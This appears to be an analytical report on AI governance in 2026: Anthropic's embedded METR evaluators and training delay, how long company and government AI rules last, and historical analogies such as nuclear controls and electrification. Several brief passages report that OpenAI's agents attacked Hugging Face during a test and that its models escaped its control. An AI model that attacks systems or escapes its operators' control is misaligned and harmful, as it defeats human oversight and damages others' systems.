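On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that safety work could not otherwise keep up. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. Employees also called for a slower pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Their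 support matters because AI developers depend on their staff, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when most employees threatened to quit after it fired Sam Altman.

Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators. These outsiders would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether a company was following its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with countries such as China. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also endorsed the call for a slowdown, though he thought companies were more likely to withhold new abilities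 from the public than to slow their research.

Evaluators could also let companies check on one another. Outsiders cannot detect how a company trains its models the way they can detect a leak of CFCs. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better if permanent evaluators can verify that companies follow them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also says some coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a joint plan the way the Southern railways' cartel did.

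Anthropic carried out its promise in 33 days. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible during negotiations. It is less clear whether OpenAI has kept its promise. Its pilot review with METR and Redwood showed that outsiders could find important flaws, but a pilot review is not the permanent access that Altman promised.

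Anthropic chose its evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. There are also only six of them. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compared them with the much larger teams of examiners who work inside big banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents, and would treat their findings as results from a pilot program. John Strand, who owns a security firm, was more enthusiastic and said companies rarely give outsiders this much access voluntarily.

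### A delay without an accident

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he wants, which would include limits on the pace of AI development. He still opposes stopping development altogether, because he believes authoritarian states would get ahead.

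The delay gives Anthropic at least six weeks to better protect its model weights and raise its standards for alignment, which means making a model's behaviour fit human values. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

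Reports differ on how much Anthropic has paused. CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models in addition to the training delay. Mathur mentions only the delay. CNN also reported that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months.

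Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry because, according to Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic is three months ahead, the delay could use up half of its lead. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market 11 days earlier. The shares still rose by 8 per cent, according to a Financial Times report cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, whom it had once counted as its closest allies.

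Anthropic has also met some of the public goals that replaced its firmer commitments. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished on 6 October, but it judged the result itself. Its plan for policies on the pace of AI research is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

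### Fast to change, easy to reverse?

The table lists these changes in the order they began. Companies rarely say when they started discussing a rule, so several decision times are unknown.

| Change | Decision time | Implementation time | Survival time by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | Unknown | Immediate | Under 9 months |
| OpenAI caps investors' profits | Unknown | Immediate for new investors | 6 years 7 months |
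| OpenAI withholds technical details of its leading models | Unknown | Immediate | 3 years 8 months, continuing |
| Anthropic pledges to pause without adequate safeguards | Unknown | Immediate, but 20 months to put the third level's safeguards in place | 2 years 5 months |
| OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation | 4 months from first plan to revised plan | Nearly 6 months | 13 months, continuing |
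| OpenAI returns to open-weight models | 2 months from Altman's comment to the announcement | 4 months | Nearly 16 months, continuing |
| Anthropic makes delays depend on rivals | Unknown | Immediate | 9 months, continuing |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Unknown | Unknown | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | A few months, by Amodei's account | 33 days | 6 weeks, continuing |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Same day | Same day | 11 days |

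This record could mean that the leaders of a few companies can change the course of AI within weeks. It could also mean that they can reverse any change just as easily, because they will still face the same rivals, investors and customers. Both could be true, since the first is mainly about how quickly companies act and the second is about how long the results last. But they lead to different predictions about rules that put a company at a disadvantage. If leaders are largely free to choose, they should be able to keep such rules after public alarm has faded. If competition determines their choices, they will drop such a rule when it starts to restrict them or when a rival catches up, and keep the rules that put them at little disadvantage.

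The history before July 2026 mostly supports the second prediction. OpenAI removed its profit cap when it needed more money from investors. Anthropic gave up its pledge before the hardest requirements applied, citing its competitors. Companies have stayed secretive about their leading models because secrecy helps them. OpenAI decided to return to open weights soon after DeepSeek gave away a strong model, which shows that competition can also reverse a commercial rule.

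OpenAI's training pauses fit both interpretations. They show that a large company can stop its most important work very quickly. But its models had just escaped its control, and it had commercial and legal reasons to stop until it had fixed the problem. Resuming training didn't break a promise either, because OpenAI had presented the pauses as temporary. It would be more informative to know whether the company keeps paying for the extra monitoring when a rival is about to overtake it.

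Anthropic's delay in November is the strongest evidence that leaders have some freedom. No accident forced the company to act, and its written rules were looser than its conduct, since it had dropped the pledge that might once have required a pause. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, written after Amodei's first essay, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero had predicted that a slowdown would not happen because the American and Chinese governments opposed it. A small slowdown did happen at one company. But better protection for model weights is also commercially valuable, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause would be.

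Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" implies that competitive pressures can change. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says this makes those companies more interested in the practices. The spread of safety frameworks fits this account, and the rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that investors do not always object to caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is less convinced. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also warns that a race to the top does little good if even the best practices are still inadequate, especially when the companies are also racing to build more powerful AI.

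Outsiders can make a company's rule last longer if they have the power to enforce it. The attorneys general kept OpenAI's non-profit in control when investors would have accepted a weaker role for it. METR has no such power over Anthropic, but it can tell the public if the company withholds METR's findings, so Anthropic would find it embarrassing to end the arrangement after a critical report. If METR publishes a critical report and Anthropic keeps the evaluators, that will be better evidence of commitment than how quickly it gave them access.

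Anthropic also has to decide in January whether to begin pre-training, and has said it may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. Starting on time would fit either interpretation. If it extended the delay after a rival had released a better model, competition alone could not easily explain the decision.

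## How quickly have governments changed their AI laws and institutions?

A president can revoke an executive order as easily as a company can drop a safety framework. On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers to tell the government when they trained very large AI models and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Other public rules on AI took years to make, and several stayed in force after the change of president.

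### Four forms of gradual change

Repeals are only a small part of what has happened to these rules. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* describes four ways institutions change, building on Thelen's earlier work with the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck.

In displacement, people replace old rules with new ones. Revolutions do this suddenly, but it can also happen slowly, as when China and Cuba moved from state-controlled institutions to markets. In layering, people add new rules without removing the old ones. A government that introduces school vouchers keeps its neighbourhood schools open, but they may weaken as families leave.

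In drift, the rules stay the same while the world changes. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for example, stayed in power partly by not giving cities more seats in parliament as voters moved there. In conversion, people put an existing institution to a new use. Later leaders of the YMCA turned it from a mainly religious organisation into a general community one.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the form of change to depend on how easily opponents can block it and how much freedom officials have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

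| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents can easily block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Opponents can rarely block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Reformers who cannot repeal a law may still be able to add to it. The law's defenders may be unable to make anyone enforce it or keep it up to date, even if they can block its repeal.

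Trump's return to office affected AI rules of several legal forms at once, which allows a rough test of how quickly each can change. He needed nobody else's approval to replace Biden's executive order on AI, and he issued his own three days after taking office. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in November 2023 to test advanced models, had no statute defining its purpose. The department kept the institute, but on 3 June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on security risks, foreign AI systems and cooperation with industry.

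The president couldn't repeal state AI laws himself. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. All of this fits the table, but it covers only one change of president, so the evidence is limited.

### Names, mandates and staff

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the order covers only documents that are not statutes. Trump could make this change in a day because it didn't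 require Congress to amend any laws. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* adds that the existing legal definition of AI applies to the new term for now, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The renaming changed the center's work less than earlier events had. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the center hired a director in April 2026 and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems were performing.

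Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

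The center still publishes some material. On 16 October, its parent institute and two security agencies issued voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the center as a contributor. This general advice is useful to developers, but it doesn't show the public how a particular model performed in tests.

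A statute would make the center harder to abolish. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a statute alone would not stop directors from leaving or oblige the center to publish its results. To require publication, Congress would have to write that duty into the law and fund it adequately.

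Britain renamed its institute with less disruption. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, building on a taskforce announced that April, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and kept its chairman, and in December 2025 it published a long report on trends in the abilities of the leading models. Its mandate narrowed slightly, but most of its work continued because dangerous capabilities had already been central to it.

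Budgets, departures and publications are a better measure of how much the two institutions changed than their names, which changed twice for the American center and once for the British institute. They suggest that the British institute changed fairly little, and that the American center became somewhat less useful to the public during a period when its name stayed the same.

### Two presidents, two sets of promises

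Trump also obtained a voluntary agreement from technology companies on 29 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI committed to four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, checks by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. They promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also promised to keep AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

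Trump called the accord "morally binding", but ABC News notes that his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play.

The accord resembles an agreement that Biden reached in July 2023, when seven companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release. Given Austin's warning about long historical comparisons, the simpler explanation seems to be that both presidents faced the same situation, rather than that the first agreement made the second more likely through path dependence. Neither president had a federal statute on frontier AI to enforce, and a president can persuade six or seven chief executives much faster than he can persuade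 Congress. Companies had a reason to agree both times, since a promise they help to write is likely to burden them less than a law.

### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The original proposal treated AI mainly as a product safety issue and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

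The act's duties begin in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate these developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were also due to begin that day, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices were due a year later.

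In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

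Formally, this is layering, since lawmakers amended the act and left most of it in place. But the delay also allows drift, because employers can keep buying software that sorts applicants before the rules for it take effect. The act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. A later starting date will therefore probably exempt more systems.

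### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of very large models in September 2024. A year later, he signed a narrower one that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

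These laws turned a norm among companies into a legal duty, but left the companies a lot of control. Under California's law, a large developer can still make an important change to its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, nearly two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Illinois used layering in August 2024, when it amended its 1979 Human Rights Act to stop employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Legislators did not have to define a dangerous model or create a regulator, because the state already had an agency and procedures for handling discrimination. However, a law made this way covers only the kinds of harm the older law was designed to address.

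### Summits and talks

International meetings have been quick to arrange and easy to redirect. Britain announced the first AI Safety Summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there about the risks of frontier AI. The next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, still dealt largely with safety. The emphasis had moved towards investment and adoption by February 2025, when France held the "AI Action Summit" in Paris. The United States and Britain declined to sign that summit's final statement. India held the "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026.

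The AI summit series that began at Bletchley is an example of conversion, in which an institution survives but its purpose changes. Each host can choose a new theme, and no treaty fixes the series' purpose. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley, has changed much less. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The review had its own chairman and a panel nominated by governments, so it did not depend on the next host sharing Britain's priorities.

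The United States and China have had to restart their talks on AI. In November 2023, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two countries did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed on a new AI dialogue, and the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

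In 2022, governments began negotiating a treaty on AI through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. They adopted the text in May 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Speed by legal form

Decision times in the table run from the first public proposal, so they leave out any private preparation.

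| Measure | Decision time | Implementation time | Survival by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 3 months | Immediate, with later deadlines for agencies | Nearly 15 months, ended |
| White House accord | Unknown | Unknown | 2 months, continuing |
| Britain's institute | 6 months from the announcement of the taskforce | Immediate | 3 years 1 month, 15 months of it under the first name |
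| Illinois employment law | 18 months | Nearly 17 months | 11 months, continuing |
| California frontier law | 9 months, or 20 from the start of the vetoed bill | 3 months | 11 months, continuing |
| New York frontier law | 9 months | 12 months | Not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act | 3 years 1 month | Stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | 2 years 4 months, with amendments |
| EU Omnibus | 8 months | Immediate | 4 months, continuing |
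| Council of Europe treaty | About 2 years | Depends on ratification | Text adopted 2 years 6 months ago |

Biden's order took three months and Britain's institute took six, while the statutes took between eight months and just over three years. The last column is much weaker evidence of durability, because most of these measures are too recent to have failed. A president who opposed Biden's order revoked it, but California has not yet had a governor and legislature hostile to its law.

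Statutes seem most vulnerable to change after they pass but before their duties begin. The EU postponed its high-risk rules during that period, and New York's legislature amended its law. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and, in August 2025, moved its starting date from February to June 2026. Companies have the most to gain from a delay before a law takes effect, because they can still avoid nearly all the costs of complying. Once they have hired staff and changed their procedures, repeal saves them less, and those that have complied may not want new rivals to avoid the expense. Pierson describes this kind of increasing return to an institution. If it holds for AI laws, they should become harder to repeal after a few years in operation, but none of these laws has been operating long enough to tell.

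### A number copied from law to law

The reporting duty in Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion individual calculations. California's vetoed bill used the same threshold, and so do the laws that California and New York later adopted. The threshold has been in use for more than three years, although the order lasted less than 15 months.

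The European Union's choice shows that legislators could easily have chosen another number. In December 2023, its negotiators agreed on 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, as the threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic" risk. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, the leading model of the day, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered it. No model then known to the public reached the American threshold. If the computing used to train the leading models grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, roughly the recent trend, the tenfold difference between the thresholds equals about 18 months of growth.

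New York's law is good evidence of copying. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with tests based on the cost of computing. The amended law instead adopted California's test for a large developer, annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul presented this as an advantage because companies would face a common standard. A third state now has a reason to use the same definitions even if it would have preferred others, much as a new railway had a reason to use its neighbours' gauge.

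Fixed thresholds for training computation cover more models each year as developers use more computing power, but better methods can also produce capable models that stay below them. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in use and by the number of words or word fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025 was built on a network that used 37 billion parameters at a time and had trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that network.

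6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, though the later training in reasoning would add something.

Europe has made its computing threshold easier to change. The European Commission can adjust it without new legislation, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature must adopt them. So far, the inherited threshold has probably done little harm in the United States, because the companies with enough revenue to face the strictest duties also train the largest models. It would matter more if a rich company built a dangerous model with much less computing power.

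### Early choices in Canada and China

*Technological trajectories as an outcome of the structure-agency interplay*, by Gherhes, Yu and colleagues, compares AI in Canada and China, which gives a longer view of whether early choices last. It draws on 125 interviews with researchers, officials, investors and companies between 2018 and 2020.

In Canada, the government-funded research institute CIFAR began supporting AI in 1983. It paid for long-term work without requiring commercial results and kept funding neural networks when few others would. In 2017, the government asked CIFAR to lead the world's first national AI strategy. The strategy, worth 125 million Canadian dollars, again concentrated on research and talent. Strict privacy laws and a cautious business culture made Canadian companies slower to turn the research into products.

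China took nearly the opposite course. Before 1978, its authorities treated AI as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and hardly anyone worked on it. Research grew in the 1980s after the country's leaders endorsed science and computing, but commercial use began to grow quickly only after 2012. By then, companies such as Baidu and Tencent had huge amounts of data and faced few restrictions on using it. Their success gave them influence over later policy, and several now help the government write standards and principles.

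Gherhes and colleagues conclude that institutions influenced the development of AI in Canada and China but did not determine it. Canada's research funding is the best evidence that an early choice lasted, since the same institute and priorities reappeared in the 2017 strategy. China is evidence of the opposite, because it became a leading country in AI despite decades of hostility to the field. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of early choices, because the two countries also differ in population, wealth and political system. Participants in a success may also exaggerate how much their institution contributed. For example, one interviewee credited Canadian protesters with ending a Google sister company's plan for a high-tech district in Toronto in 2020, while the company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

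Neither Canada nor China later did what its earlier path would suggest. Canada's early interest in AI ethics did not produce an AI statute. The government introduced a bill in June 2022, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. China's regulation had been lax, but it published draft rules for services like ChatGPT in April 2023 and put binding ones into effect about four months later, in August.

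## Where do historical analogies for AI fail?

Forecasting AI's future from the history of other technologies is even harder than forecasting a country's AI laws from its own past, because the forecaster has to assume that AI will follow the same course as a very different technology, such as nuclear weapons.

An argument from analogy infers that a new case will turn out like a past one because the two share some features. The inference depends on a mechanism that connects those features to the outcome, and it fails if some difference between the cases stops that mechanism from working. An article on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation describes how American officials in 1965 argued over which past crisis Vietnam resembled. South Korea and South Vietnam both had a hostile communist neighbour to the north, and American troops had saved South Korea by driving back an army that had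 crossed a border. George Ball, an under-secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam's enemy was largely inside the country already and that its government was much less stable. The method that had worked in Korea depended on conditions that South Vietnam lacked.

Most differences between two cases don't matter to a given inference. The philosopher Mary Hesse called a feature "neutral" if nobody knows yet whether both cases share it. Historical analogies for AI have many neutral features, because so much about AI's future is uncertain.

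In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reviews 55 analogies for AI, grouped by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its wider effects. The choice of analogy can affect policy. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives Maas's examples of a "critical strategic asset", which a government has reason to guard closely, and a "generally enabling technology", which it has reason to spread. Maas considers neither term strictly right or wrong. That is reasonable for descriptions, but people also use analogies to make predictions, which can be wrong.

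Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, matches different analogies to different kinds of AI. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Looser rules like the internet's may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on early safeguards at Asilomar. He is wary of copying the rules for encryption. But the same model can move between these categories. Training it may take a huge data centre, but if someone publishes or steals the weights, other people can run it far more cheaply.

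### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of June 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the Baruch Plan to a report by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it wanted a United Nations agency to own all the world's uranium production and run every dangerous plant, while the United States gave up its bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, left mining and refining to private companies. He also insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and on a survey of Soviet resources as the first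 step. The United States would have learned Soviet secrets before giving up much, and could then have walked away.

The Soviet Union replied with a plan under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

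Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them things that the Soviet Union regarded as vital to its defence. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, so they rely more on the record of how officials reasoned than on the plan's failure.

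Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the story of the Baruch Plan to superintelligent AI and tentatively concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. One failed plan cannot establish this, but it gets some support from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than Baruch proposed, and still exists. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly argues that states adopted the controls they could agree on instead of the most foolproof ones.

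Proposals to copy nuclear controls usually treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. But an AI system also needs software and weights.

| | Can a thief copy it? | Can inspectors count it? | How much does a developer or bomb-maker need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | No | Yes, with access to the plants | A roughly fixed amount |
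| AI chips | No | Yes, but many have ordinary uses, and customers can rent them from abroad | Fewer each year for a model of given ability |
| Training software and methods | Yes | No | One copy |
| Model weights | Yes | No | One copy |

Chips are the best match, because few factories can make the most advanced ones and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. However, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could build an equally capable model with one sixty-fourth of the computing. A limit on chips could delay a dangerous model, but inspectors would have to keep lowering it to prevent one.

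Model weights are much harder to contain than uranium. The reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 has 671 billion of these adjustable numbers and takes up about 700 gigabytes, so someone with a gigabit internet connection could copy it in about an hour and a half. Encryption is a closer analogy for this purpose. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad despite export controls. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

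Hatz lists common objections to the nuclear analogy, including that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and is developed mainly by private companies. These are good reasons not to copy nuclear institutions, but they don't weaken the point about transparency and security. That problem may even be worse for AI, because an inspector who learns how a rival trains its models could help others do the same. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret even from the METR evaluators who work in its offices.

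Another difference matters more for the prospects of a treaty. Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, and they see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off similarly. If it never does, the condition that made the nuclear treaty possible may never arise for AI. Nobody knows whether it will level off, so this is one of Hesse's neutral features.

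American officials also misjudged the Soviet Union's access to uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviets lacked good ore and could not quickly exploit poor ore, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most American planners. Governments that rely on controlling chips could likewise underestimate a rival's chip factories.

Nuclear history still suggests that a rival will resist an agreement that makes it reveal its secrets first or preserves the leader's advantage. But it gives little reason to hope that governments could contain AI for decades by controlling one physical ingredient.

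### Electricity

By the late 1980s, American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet the country's productivity was growing slowly. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared this with the slow electrification of factories. In 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electricity had reached 3 per cent of American homes and drove less than 5 per cent of factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

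*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In an ordinary steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first factories to use electricity just replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and shafts.

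Factories later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required instead of lining them up under a shaft. According to figures that Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 28 per cent in the 20 years to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next ten. David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, measured productivity as output relative to labour and capital combined. It grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then, from 1919, by more than 5 per cent a year. Manufacturers were also adopting the assembly line, so electricity was not the only reason for the growth.

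David's analogy did fairly well as a forecast. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, as he had thought possible, though it slowed again about ten years later. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version from 1989, David conceded that the analogy had many limits if taken literally.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the same history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving a model, turning it into useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies, laws and habits change slowly, particularly in work where mistakes are dangerous.

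Figures on AI's early adoption seem to contradict this. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39 per cent of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took about three years to reach 20 per cent adoption, and the internet took about two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product is very different from depending on it. The survey by Bick and his colleagues also implied that AI was helping with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

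*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) answers critics of the analogy between computers and electricity, who said that computers were spreading much faster than electricity had. By one measure, computers took 18 years to go as far as electric power had gone in 25. But much of the gain in factories had come from the motors that drove machines on the factory floor, and the share of these motors had grown by about 26 per cent a year, almost the same rate as for computers. Critics also pointed out that computing was getting cheaper much faster than electricity had. David found that the price of electricity fell by just 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. He concluded only that prices were not a good enough reason to dismiss the analogy.

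AI differs from electricity in ways that could shorten the delay. A factory owner often had to wait until buildings and machines wore out, whereas an office worker can use an AI model on the computer she already has. A model can also help reorganise the work by writing software and drafting new procedures, which a motor could not do. But models improve every few months, which gives a company a reason to put off reorganising its work around any one of them.

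The history of electrification therefore suggests that companies will get most of AI's benefits only after they reorganise, but it gives no reason to expect the reorganisation to take another 40 years. AI could also become dangerous before it makes companies more productive. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the attack didn't depend on how many companies had reorganised around them. People may have decades to influence how employers use AI, but much less time to make its development safe.

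### The internet

It is only partly true that engineers built the internet as an open network while lawmakers stayed away. Some people cite this history as evidence that governments should leave a new technology alone, and others as evidence that governments wait too long to regulate.

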